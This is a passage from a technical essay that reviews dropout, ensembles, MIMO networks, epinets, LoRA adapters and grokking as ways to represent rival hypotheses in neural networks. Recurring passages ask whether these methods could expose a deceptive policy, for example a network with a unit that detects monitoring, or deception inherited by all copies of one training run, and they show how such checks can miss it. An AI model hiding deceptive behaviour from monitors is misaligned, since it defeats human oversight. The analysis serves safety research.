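Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with K = 500 and 3,200 observations with a mean of 10. One data set had a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 10. They collected a million outputs from each trained network with dropout on. The last column of the table adds σ²/n for comparison.

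| Drop rate | Standard deviation of the data | Predicted variance | Measured variance | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

Raising the drop rate from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplied the measured variance by three or four. Making the data ten times as spread out multiplies the posterior variance by a hundred, but it raised the measured variance by only 31% at a drop rate of 0.2 and 16% at 0.5.

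All four measured values are above the prediction. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the differences to sampling noise, but a million outputs are enough to estimate a variance to within a fraction of a percent. More likely, training on noisy data left the weights slightly unequal. The variance is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights, and for a given total weight that sum is smallest when all the weights are equal. Noisier data would make the weights less equal and so raise the variance, which fits the pattern in the table.

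The formula therefore implies that the variance does not shrink as observations accumulate, though the experiment did not test this by varying their number. For the data with standard deviation 1, a posterior variance of 0.050 would be correct after 20 observations but is 160 times too large after 3,200.

The variance depends on things unrelated to how much the network has learned. For a large network it is close to ȳ²(1 − p) ÷ (Kp), so doubling the number of units halves it. It also grows with the square of the predicted value. If the observations were temperatures averaging 10 degrees Celsius, recording them in kelvin would raise the average to about 283 and multiply the variance by about 800.

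Larger networks showed some of the same behaviour. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a network with several layers, one input and one output on 32,000 noisy samples whose average was 0.5 for every input. With dropout before the last layer and no bias term (a constant added to the output, which dropout never removes), the network's variance was the same for every input and rose with the drop rate. When the last layer had a bias term, the network set all its weights to zero and stored 0.5 in the bias, so every subnetwork gave 0.5 and the variance was zero. A posterior would also be very narrow after 32,000 samples, but a network that stored the average in its bias after three samples would also have zero variance.

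The two terms of the training objective explain this result. Variation between subnetworks increases the training loss, so training reduces it as far as the network's design permits. A network with a bias term can make a constant prediction with no variation between subnetworks.

On noise-free curves, the uncertainty bands widened where the curve was high and narrowed where it was low. Verdoja and Kyrki had seen the same effect degrade uncertainty estimates in a robot navigation system. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, since the non-linear layers that follow can reduce the effect.

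### Choosing the drop rate

Defenders of the Bayesian account can reply that the problem comes from fixing the drop rate in advance. Practitioners usually try several rates and choose the one whose uncertainty estimates best match the errors, and several methods learn the rate during training. In the one-layer example, a drop rate of about 0.16% would give the correct posterior variance for the data with standard deviation 1. With ten times as many observations, the rate would have to be about ten times lower, and a learned rate could in principle make that adjustment.

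Gillis and Trappenberg list other refinements, including different measures of closeness to the posterior and dropping connections instead of units. They note that the advantage of ensembles over approximate Bayesian methods shrinks once the members are properly calibrated. Still, they regard Monte Carlo dropout as a lightweight, widely used baseline that generally does worse than an ensemble, especially on inputs unlike the training data. They attribute this to the subnetworks being highly correlated and close to a single solution.

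Tuning the dropout rate can correct how widely the subnetworks' predictions vary on inputs whose answers the designers know. If an honest policy and a deceptive policy agree on all those inputs, the tuning data contain no disagreement between them to tune the rate against.

### Functions around one solution and functions from separate runs

Whether subnetworks differ in substance depends on their predictions. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared functions sampled around one trained network with networks trained separately from different random starting points. The networks were image classifiers, tested mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

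"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" describes four ways to sample around a trained network. One applies dropout at randomly chosen rates, and another moves the parameters in random directions. The other two draw parameters from Gaussian distributions fitted to their values late in training. One of these treats each parameter separately, and the other keeps the main directions in which the parameters varied together.

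Fort and colleagues first measured the share of images on which a sampled function and the original network chose different labels. Damaging a network can easily produce such disagreement. Suppose a network is right on 90% of images, and some of its predicted labels are replaced at random until its accuracy falls to 85%. By Fort and colleagues' formula, the damaged version disagrees with the original on about 5.6% of images, although it is not a rival hypothesis. Two networks that were each 90% accurate but made unrelated errors would disagree on about 19%, with no loss of accuracy. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement by the sampled function's error rate and plotted the result against accuracy.

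Separately trained networks did better on this plot than all four ways of sampling around one solution, including dropout. The separately trained networks were about as accurate as the original network and disagreed with it more than the sampled ones did, though still less than networks with unrelated errors would. Their advantage grew on harder tasks and with more powerful networks. Experiments on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes) gave the same pattern.

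A second measure applies to a group of functions. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for equally weighted members is the disagreement term of BALD up to a constant factor. Fort and colleagues computed it for five samples of each kind, on photographs of house numbers that the networks had never trained on:

| Source of the five functions | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
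| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points along one training run | 0.153 |
| Bell curve over the main directions of variation | 0.087 |
| Bell curve for each parameter separately | 0.034 |

Ideally, hypotheses that fit photographs of animals and vehicles equally well would disagree strongly about house numbers, which are not in the training data. Separate runs disagreed between 2.5 and 11 times as much as functions sampled from one run. The paper gives no figure for dropout on this measure, so the evidence against dropout comes from the first measure.

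Distance in parameter space was a poor guide to difference in behaviour, because samples around one solution could lie far from it and still make nearly the same predictions. The researchers conclude that methods such as dropout explore one mode, meaning one distinct function, while separate training runs reach several.

These were small image classifiers, and the largest network on CIFAR-10 reached 90% accuracy. Separate training does not guarantee useful disagreement either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that separately trained language models share many errors.

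### Dropout in language models

Researchers have nevertheless applied Monte Carlo dropout to language models, because training several models takes so much compute. In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) ran each text 100 times through models from the Gemma, Llama and Phi families, at a drop rate of 0.1, and computed BALD for every token. BALD correlated more closely with the model's loss on the token than with the entropy of its prediction, while the average entropy of the runs correlated more closely with the prediction's entropy. To avoid the 100 runs, they used the loss to select the quarter of tokens on which to concentrate training. This improved performance on tasks like those in the training data, but the models overfitted unless a second objective kept their other predictions stable.

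The scores rose steadily with the drop rate. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that BALD measures epistemic uncertainty, since more noise in the parameters should mean more uncertainty about them. But changing the drop rate of a trained model doesn't change what the model has learned, so the size of the score reflects a setting the researchers chose, as in the one-layer network. The scores also varied between models, partly because the Phi model had dropout at three levels and the Llama models had it only in attention, the mechanism that combines information from earlier tokens. A threshold for sending queries would have to be set separately for each model and drop rate.

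Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, went further and turned on dropout in models released with it disabled. They were training small "student" models to imitate larger "teachers" and wanted to skip examples on which the teacher was unreliable. For each reliability score, they turned on all the dropout layers, set the attention dropout rate to 0.1, ran the model three times and then restored its original settings.

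They tested whether this produced a usable signal on two of their teachers, GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B. All 500 test sequences had a BALD score above zero, with averages of 0.049 and 0.152, and the probability of the top token moved by 0.07 to 0.08 between runs. This is a weak test because BALD is positive whenever the runs give different probabilities, so almost any random disturbance would pass. A stronger test would check whether the disturbance has more effect where the model lacks knowledge.

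Even if dropout only added noise unrelated to what a model knows, its runs would disagree more on some inputs than on others. Suppose dropout raises the model's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no") by 0.5 in one run and lowers them by 0.5 in the next. From a starting probability of 0.5, the two runs give 0.62 and 0.38, a disagreement of 0.044 bits. From 0.99, they give 0.994 and 0.984, a disagreement of 0.0018 bits, about 25 times less. A model that had correctly learned that a coin was fair would therefore receive a high disagreement score, although more data would teach it nothing.

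Such a ranking can still be useful. Sengupta and colleagues avoid comparing raw scores by skipping a training update when the teacher's score is high relative to its own past scores and the student's score is low relative to its own. On five teacher–student pairs, adding this rule to their own training objective raised the average overlap between the students' answers and reference answers by 0.5 to 2.9 points out of 100. Adding it to the standard objective lowered the average for all five pairs, by 0.05 to 3.9 points, so the gain depends on the training objective.

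It is also unclear whether the rule identifies what the teacher does not know. Another language model graded the teacher's factual accuracy at 25.2 out of 100 on the sequences the rule rejected and 28.6 on the rest. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and neither was the difference in a second comparison (p = 0.26), so Sengupta and colleagues do not claim that the rule selects sequences with factual errors. The three extra runs added 42% to training time on instruction-following tasks and about 170% on code.

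### Weights without evidence, members without policies of their own

Subnetworks satisfy the first requirement for a mixture guarantee, because a researcher can fix which units are off and run that subnetwork on any input. In a language model, the same units have to stay off for a whole answer. If the selection changes at every token, no single subnetwork produces the answer. Subnetworks can also meet the fourth requirement, because the runs can finish before the system acts, although each one requires a full pass through the network.

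The weights are the larger problem. In Monte Carlo dropout, a subnetwork's weight is the probability of drawing it, which depends only on the drop rate and the number of units removed, so observations don't change one subnetwork's weight relative to another's. Bayes' rule would change the weights drastically. In the one-layer network with a drop rate of 0.2, a typical subnetwork predicts a value about 0.22 away from 10. After 3,200 observations with standard deviation 1 and an average of 10, its likelihood is about e⁻⁸⁰ times that of a subnetwork that predicts exactly 10. Subnetworks that keep 409 units are off by about 0.22, yet dropout draws them about 60% as often as those that keep 400, the number needed to predict 10.

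Using the dropout weights in the conservative imitator's top-set rule would defeat the rule's purpose. With 500 units, a drop rate of 0.2 and an α of 10⁻⁴, the complete network has the highest weight, followed by the 500 subnetworks that lack one unit and then those that lack two. The top set is full after about 8,500 members, so it would contain only near-copies of the complete network, none lacking more than two units. At a drop rate of one half, all 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ subnetworks have the same weight, and arbitrary tie-breaking chooses the 10,000 that fit in the top set, as in Holtman's objection to the imitator.

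Better mixture weights would not add a trustworthy subnetwork to the mixture. The subnetworks share parameters that were trained to make all of them fit the same data, and Fort and colleagues' results suggest that they remain variations on one function. If the complete network implements a deceptive policy, most subnetworks will probably implement it too, with some added errors.

An exception could arise if the deceptive behaviour depends on a single unit that detects monitoring, and the network behaves honestly without it. At a drop rate of 0.1, that unit is off in a tenth of the runs, so the subnetworks would split 9 to 1 between two policies, and a query rule could detect the disagreement. A hundred runs would almost certainly include some honest ones, but three runs would include none 73% of the time. If any one of five units were enough to detect monitoring, all five would be off in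 only 1 run in 100,000. Training with dropout encourages this kind of redundancy, because a network that relies on a single unit fails whenever that unit is dropped.

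## Can one network be built to hold several hypotheses?

Dropout subnetworks tend to stay close to one function. Designers can instead build several ensemble members into one network and set up training so that they learn different functions. The benchmark is an ensemble of separately trained networks.

### Several heads, one or several inputs

The simplest design attaches several output layers, or heads, to one shared body. Each head starts from its own random weights and learns the same task from the same internal features. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) found that such heads made nearly identical predictions on every test image. We should expect this because, once the features are fixed, fitting an output layer with the usual loss and a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so the heads' random starts stop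 mattering.

Their own design, the multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network, changes the input as well:

1. Widen the first layer so that the network takes M images at once, and attach M heads.
2. During training, fill the M slots with unrelated images, and train each head to label only the image in its own slot.
3. In use, put the same image in every slot and average the M predictions.

The first head labels the image in slot 1. The image in slot 2 doesn't help with that, so the head learns to ignore it, and the network divides into M subnetworks. To check this, Havasi and colleagues varied the image in one slot at a time and recorded which of the network's 8,190 internal values changed. Almost every value responded to only one slot.

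They compared MIMO with two other ways of sharing weights. TreeNet members share the early layers but have their own late layers. BatchEnsemble members share all the weights, and each adjusts them with its own small set of numbers. The table gives CIFAR-100 results for a classifier with 36 million parameters. The last column comes from a separate comparison on CIFAR-10.

| Design | Members | Accuracy | Log loss | Time per image | Difference between members |
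|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 79.8% | 0.875 | 0.63 ms | |
| Heads on one body | 3 | 79.5% | 0.834 | 0.64 ms | Almost none |
| TreeNet | 3 | 80.8% | 0.777 | 0.96 ms | Some |
| BatchEnsemble | 4 | 81.5% | 0.740 | 2.55 ms | Some |
| MIMO | 3 | 82.0% | 0.690 | 0.64 ms | As much as separate networks |
| Separate networks | 4 | 82.7% | 0.666 | 2.54 ms | The standard of comparison |

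MIMO adds only 0.03% to the number of parameters. It takes less computation to run than an ensemble, but training it took about as much, because Havasi and colleagues repeated each training example several times.

The subnetworks also share the network's limited capacity, so each one gets less accurate as M grows. The combined prediction was best with two to four members. On ImageNet, a standard network (ResNet-50) didn't have enough capacity for even two independent members. Havasi and colleagues then put the same image in both slots for 60% of the training examples, which let the members share features. With this change, the two-member network reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary single-member network. The members become more alike as the slots match more often, and if the slots always matched, the design would be little more than a shared network body with two output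 heads.

Language models probably have even less room for separate subnetworks, because their loss keeps falling as designers add parameters. If two subnetworks each took half the units in every layer, each would have about a quarter of the connections. According to the curves that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to public language models, a model a quarter of the size has 30% to 54% more avoidable loss, which is the loss above that of a perfect predictor.

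### A random index

An epistemic neural network takes a second input, a random index z, and each value of z turns the network into a different complete rule. An ordinary ensemble is a special case in which z picks one of K networks with equal probability, as *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) notes. The version that Osband and colleagues propose, the epinet, is a small network added to a large one that may already be trained. The output for each z is a sum of three parts:

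output = large network's output + trainable part, which depends on z + fixed random part, which also depends on z

Training never changes the fixed random part. It adjusts the trainable part until the sum fits the data for every likely value of z.

Suppose the fixed part raises the log-odds of "duck" by 2 for half the values of z and lowers them by 2 for the rest. If the training data contain many drawings that people label "rabbit" or "duck" equally often, the trainable part learns to cancel the fixed part on such drawings, and every z gives "duck" a probability of 1/2. On a drawing unlike anything in training, the trainable part hasn't learned to do this, so half the values of z give 0.88 and the other half 0.12. The average is 1/2 in both cases, but the disagreement between values of z is 0 bits in the first and 0.47 bits in the second.

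The epinet is consistent with the proof by Bengs and colleagues that a loss on single outcomes cannot reward a network for reporting its epistemic uncertainty. The epinet trains on such a loss, but its variation comes from its fixed random part, and the loss removes that variation only where there are data. How much remains elsewhere depends on the size and form of the random part, which the designers choose. Osband and colleagues say this choice is essential for good performance.

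In one simple case, the epinet's spread of functions provably approaches the exact Bayesian posterior as the dimension of z grows. In this case the true function is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the training targets include suitable random noise tied to z. The distribution of z stays fixed, but the share of z values that produce a given function comes to match that function's posterior weight.

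The main experiment in "Epistemic Neural Networks" attached epinets to trained ImageNet classifiers, kept the classifiers' weights frozen and measured the loss on joint predictions of several labels. An epinet did better than an ensemble of 100 networks while using fewer parameters than two of them. It also beat MIMO and dropout, even after the researchers had tuned those methods for joint predictions. Accuracy on single images hardly changed. The large network runs once per image, and only the small part has to run again for each z, the random input that selects a member, so a system could sample thousands of members before acting. All the members share one large network, and the trainable part takes little more than that network's last layer of features as input.

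### Adapters on one language model

For language models, the usual low-memory ensemble uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a trained model and learns a small correction to each of its weight matrices, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the matrix itself. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained several of these adapters on one base model, because in many settings even five copies of a large model don't fit in memory. They report consistent gains in accuracy and better uncertainty estimates. Each adapter gives a complete rule but needs its own run through the model.

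Better uncertainty estimates do not show that the adapters disagree in a useful way. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports that a single adapter was better calibrated than an explicit ensemble of 16 members in most of its experiments, and that too high a rank can make calibration worse. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from training few parameters. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) trains five adapters on Mistral-7B with a penalty that treats the original model as the prior and so favours hypotheses close to that model.

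*Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied reward models, which score outputs by how much people would like them. One reward model picked the summary it scored highest, and other reward models then scored the same summary. Models from the same pretraining run also overrated the summary, while models from other pretraining runs agreed with the first model much less. Fine-tuning ensemble members separately did not remove the errors they shared from pretraining.

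### Visible and invisible uncertainty

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure how much of a language model's uncertainty such a committee can reveal. They start from the avoidable loss, which they argue equals epistemic uncertainty when a model is calibrated, and split it in two:

average loss of the members − unavoidable loss = visible part + invisible part

The visible part, or spread, is the loss that pooling the members' predictions removes. The invisible part is the avoidable loss that remains after pooling. The researchers pool predictions by taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescaling it to sum to one.

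Suppose a coin always lands heads, and two members give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average loss is 0.58 bits. The pooled prediction is 0.75, with a loss of 0.42 bits, so 0.16 bits of the average loss are visible and 0.42 are invisible. If both members had given heads a probability of 0.5, they would agree perfectly and the full 1 bit of loss would be invisible.

They applied this to 72 groups of public language models and to small character-level models they trained themselves. The test text came from web pages collected in August 2026, to limit overlap with the models' training data. Within each family, the visible part falls as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part also falls as a power of N, but faster. The table covers four sets of models whose developers released several training runs that differ only in random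 seed. It gives the visible share for the smallest and largest models in each fit, rescaled to estimate the share with an unlimited number of members.

| Model family | Parameters | Exponent, visible part | Exponent, invisible part | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 | 10.0% to 11.7% |
| DataDecide, C4 text | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 | 9.5% to 11.8% |
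| DataDecide, Dolma text | 191 million to 1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 | 9.5% to 11.6% |
| Delphi | 447 million to 9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 | 9.3% to 14.4% |

Even the best of these committees misses about six-sevenths of the avoidable loss. The visible shares are probably too high, because they are calculated by treating the lowest loss any tested model had reached as unavoidable, and a perfect predictor would do better. With the lowest estimate of unavoidable loss that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible, the visible share for the largest Delphi models drops from 14.4% to 8.7%. The exponents for the visible part don't depend on this estimate.

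In the character-level models, disagreement also changed very little with further text once training had supplied about 25 bytes per parameter. A posterior over a correct set of hypotheses would keep narrowing. Separately trained networks therefore differ partly for reasons that more evidence of the same kind does not remove, so their spread does not directly measure posterior uncertainty.

A committee also uses resources that could go into one larger model. On ordinary text, the larger single model usually had the lower loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that ensembles will outperform the single model once they are large enough, but for a pair of Pythia-type models, their estimate of that size ranges from about 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per member.

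### Splitting late

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how much spread remains when copies of a partly trained model continue training on the rest of the text in different orders. They used character-level models of up to 170 million parameters and compared each pair of copies with two models that shared nothing.

| Training done before the split | Spread kept | Training work saved for a pair |
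|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% to 104% | 0.25% |
| 2.5% | 83% to 97% | 1.25% |
| 12.5% | 66% to 72% | 6% |
| 62.5% | 25% to 38% | 31% |

Their fitted law, with b for the training done before the split and T for the total, is:

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (b ÷ T)^0.445

Because the exponent is close to one half, the spread falls steeply at first. Sharing the first quarter of training removes 46% of it, sharing half removes 63%, and sharing nine-tenths removes 82%, while the work saved grows only in proportion to the shared part. The law is an approximation within the tested range. At b = T, where all training is shared, the copies are identical and have no spread, but the formula gives 14% of the original spread. Each point comes from one parent model and one comparison pair per size.

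Pairs of LoRA adapters trained from a model frozen at the 62.5% mark kept even less spread, 9% to 18% of that of independent pairs. Pooling two adapters gave a higher loss than continuing to train one full copy. The adapters used different training settings from the full copies, so rank alone may not explain the gap. *LoRA-Ensemble* reports favourable diversity, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that its comparison ensemble also shared a pretrained body, so the two results are compatible.

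Rewarding the copies for disagreeing does not fix this. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gave one copy a bonus for differing from the other, and the spread grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But the average member got worse by enough to cancel 93% to 106% of the added spread. Most of the new disagreement came from a weaker member, not from another hypothesis that explains the data equally well.

### What a cheap committee inherits

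Suppose a training run has a 1/2 chance of producing a deceptive policy rather than an honest one, and the outcome is settled early. Five independent runs would all produce deceptive policies with probability 1/32, and would produce a mix of deceptive and honest policies with probability 15/16. Five copies of one run's network, made after the outcome is settled, would all be deceptive with probability 1/2 and all honest otherwise. Continued training won't produce a mix among the copies unless the remaining data include circumstances in which the two policies act differently.

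The timing of the split therefore matters. If deception arose only in the last stage of training, copies made from an earlier model could still differ. If it arose during pretraining, a committee of adapters would inherit it, and the small draft models of Park and colleagues probably would too, since they learn to imitate one large model's predictions. Researchers would need to know when a policy becomes fixed to choose a safe point for the split, and they can't learn this from the spread measurements, which average over ordinary text. Even the figure of 1/32 is optimistic, since separately trained models share many errors.

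All these designs meet two of the four requirements by construction. Their members can each give a prediction for the same input, and the system can compare those predictions before it acts. MIMO's main difficulty is keeping its members separate in a network with no spare capacity.

Networks built to hold several hypotheses meet the weight requirement only in form. Each of M members has weight 1/M, so with five members the conservative imitator's top set includes all of them for any α up to 1/5. Equal weights are legitimate if the members are fair samples from the posterior, as in the epinet's linear case. Even then, five samples include a policy with posterior weight 0.1 only 41% of the time. Reweighting the members by Bayes' rule on fresh data makes things worse. In the largest character-level models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the loss typically varied by about 0.001 nats per byte between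 training runs. After a million bytes of new text, a difference of that size makes one member's weight e¹⁰⁰⁰ times the other's, and the top set shrinks to a single member.

Nothing guarantees that any member is trustworthy. An epinet attached to a deceptive model might still cause a useful query, because its random part varies most on inputs unlike the training data, and an unmonitored situation may be such an input. But the variation must be large relative to the model's confidence. If the model gives a harmful action a probability of 0.999 and the epinet shifts the log-odds by 1 up or down, the members' probabilities run from about 0.997 to 0.9996. The conservative imitator would then take the harmful action without querying at least 99.7% of the time.

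## Are memorizing and generalizing circuits rival hypotheses?

MIMO networks and epinets are designed to hold several hypotheses, but ordinary training can also leave two solutions to one task inside a single network. One is a memorizing circuit, which recalls the training examples, and the other is a generalizing circuit, which applies a rule that also works on new examples. Like an honest and a deceptive policy, the two circuits agree on all the training data but can differ on any other input.

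### Grokking

The best-understood case is grokking, a training pattern that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named. A network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples but does no better than chance on held-out ones. If training continues long past that point, the network learns to answer the held-out examples too. This takes more training on smaller datasets.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. Their task was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113 as hours wrap around on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers, and a small one-layer transformer trained on 30% of them. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but it got most of the other pairs wrong until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).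 The finished network adds two numbers a and b like this:

1. It turns each number into an angle, 2πk × a ÷ 113 for the number a, at a few frequencies k, and stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. It combines these with trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of 2πk × (a + b − c) ÷ 113 and adds the results over the frequencies. The cosine is 1 at every frequency if c is the right answer.

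The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At a single frequency, the right answer has a cosine of 1 and the next-best answers 0.998, so the right answer stands out only in the sum. Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation on the network's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities for each answer. Weighted sums of these cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network's performance much worse, while deleting everything else reduced the loss on all pairs by 70%.

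They then applied the same deletions to earlier versions of the network, which gave two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it measures how well the generalizing circuit works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the memorizing solution works without the rule.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
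|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Falls suddenly |

For 8,000 epochs, the network contained both a memorizing circuit and a growing generalizing one, but its loss on unseen pairs did not reflect this. That loss fell only during cleanup, when weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorizing components and left the network with one solution again.

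### Which circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the takeover by the size of the weights each circuit needs. Training with weight decay minimizes this total, in which λ sets the strength of the penalty:

average loss on the training examples + λ × ½ × the sum of the squared weights

Once the network gets every training example right, it can still reduce its loss by raising the logits of the correct answers, which makes it more confident. Larger logits usually need larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces a large logit from small weights. The memorizing circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn, but the generalizing circuit is more efficient, so training gradually shifts weight to it.

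Varma and colleagues check this reasoning with a constructed model that adds the two circuits' logits. Suppose each circuit's penalty grows with the square of the logit it contributes, and the memorizing circuit's penalty is four times as high for the same logit. The smallest total penalty for giving the right answer a logit of 10 comes from taking 8 from the generalizing circuit and 2 from the memorizing one. That total is 8² + 4 × 2² = 80, compared with 100 for the generalizing circuit alone. If the penalties grow only in proportion to the logit, the generalizing circuit alone gives the smallest total. They prove that training can favour either a blend or a single circuit, depending on how quickly the penalty grows.

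A memorizing circuit has to store every additional training example, while a generalizing circuit can apply the same rule to all of them. "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tests the effect of dataset size by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on datasets large enough to produce almost purely generalizing circuits. With more data, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit, but the generalizing networks did not. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorization is more efficient.

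This led to two predictions that nobody had tested. The first was that a network that has already generalized should lose the ability if it continues training on too small a subset of its data. Varma and colleagues observed this loss, which they call ungrokking. Once the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs dropped sharply from near-perfect to near zero, and the drop came at the same size for every strength of weight decay, as predicted. The second prediction was that a network trained near this critical size could settle into a lasting blend of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least 6 settled at partial accuracy, including one at 83%.

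The strength of a circuit is therefore not a posterior weight. A Bayesian learner could not ungrok when retrained on a subset of its data, because the full dataset would already have eliminated any rule that fits only the subset. The network's balance between circuits depends on which ones fit its current training data with the smallest weights. If a deceptive policy needed smaller weights than an honest one, weight decay would favour it.

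The explanation is incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, perhaps because gradient descent also has a similar bias. The explanation also assumes two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, whereas many kinds contribute to each prediction in a language model. Delayed generalization does not by itself imply two circuits. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found the same delay in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are not neural networks. The evidence for two solutions in the addition network comes from analyzing its internal computations.

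### Circuits that share their parts

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) looked for competing subnetworks in BERT, an early language model. They trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Counting shared words works well on the usual examples, but it fails on some pairs in a test set called HANS. For instance, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor".

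Pruning removed about half of the model's components while keeping its predictions as close as possible to the original's. Repeating this with twelve random seeds gave twelve subnetworks, each within about 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary examples. On HANS the subnetworks differed widely. For sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply "The actor ran", their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. One subnetwork scored 41.4% on swapped subjects and objects but 18.0% on the "if" sentences, while another scored 19.5% on the swaps and 50.2% on the "if" sentences.

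All the subnetworks, even those that did not generalize at all, shared nine attention heads (the units that move information between words). Several of these heads attend to words that appear in both sentences, as the shortcut would require. Bhaskar and colleagues found that removing the shared heads damaged the general solution. It should have stayed intact if the shortcut and the general solution were separate, rival hypotheses, as the evidence so far suggested.

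| Heads removed from the full model | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy on swapped subjects and objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One shared head | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three shared heads | 80.4% | 3.6% |

The smallest subnetwork that could match the model's accuracy on HANS also grew as the model learned to generalize, whereas in grokking it shrinks. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns the shortcut and then adds heads that build on it. A researcher can still run the shortcut without the added heads, but an error in the shared heads affects both solutions. The same pattern appeared in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalize differently.

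Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found a similar dependence in small transformers that had to memorize wrong answers. One model learned four-digit addition from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had a random wrong sum. By step 4,000 it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted examples, although it had never seen those answers. It then learned to reproduce the wrong answers, but still computed the correct ones as an intermediate step. The logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to its intermediate layers, gave the correct digit at layer 2 for about 50% of the corrupted examples and the memorized digit for about 10%. At layer 3 it gave the memorized digit for nearly all of them.

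In a second task, the model had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" and memorize wrong answers to some of them. Erasing the mentor's identity from the model's internal state also damaged its recall of the wrong answers, even though those answers do not in principle depend on the mentor. The circuit for general reasoning appeared to be a subset of the circuit for memorized answers.

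Two solutions can also use the same parts of a network at different stages of training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters after seeing two labelled examples. The model could copy the label of the matching example, or it could recall the character's label from training and look for it in the prompt. To see which strategy dominated, they swapped the two labels in the prompt, so that the strategies gave opposite answers. Copying dominated at first and memory later, with both present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

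The second layer barely changed during this transition. The strategy depended on whether the first layer's heads attended to the previous item or the current one. Midway, the network followed each strategy on about half of the swapped prompts. Accuracy alone cannot show whether it split its prediction 50:50 on every prompt or made a confident choice that varied from prompt to prompt.

In larger language models, researchers have studied a competition between recalling a fact and copying a false statement from the prompt. If a prompt asserts that the capital of Australia is Sydney and then asks for the capital, recall gives "Canberra" and copying gives "Sydney". In such a test, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer 4.13% of the time, and *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that removing two attention heads cut this to 0.65%. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports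 that the same heads suppressed the true answer when the prompt contained it instead of the false one. The heads therefore seem to work against copying, whatever the copied word is, rather than represent a factual hypothesis, so running them alone would not give a factual model. Dotsinski (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the original findings but saw much less specialization among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model.

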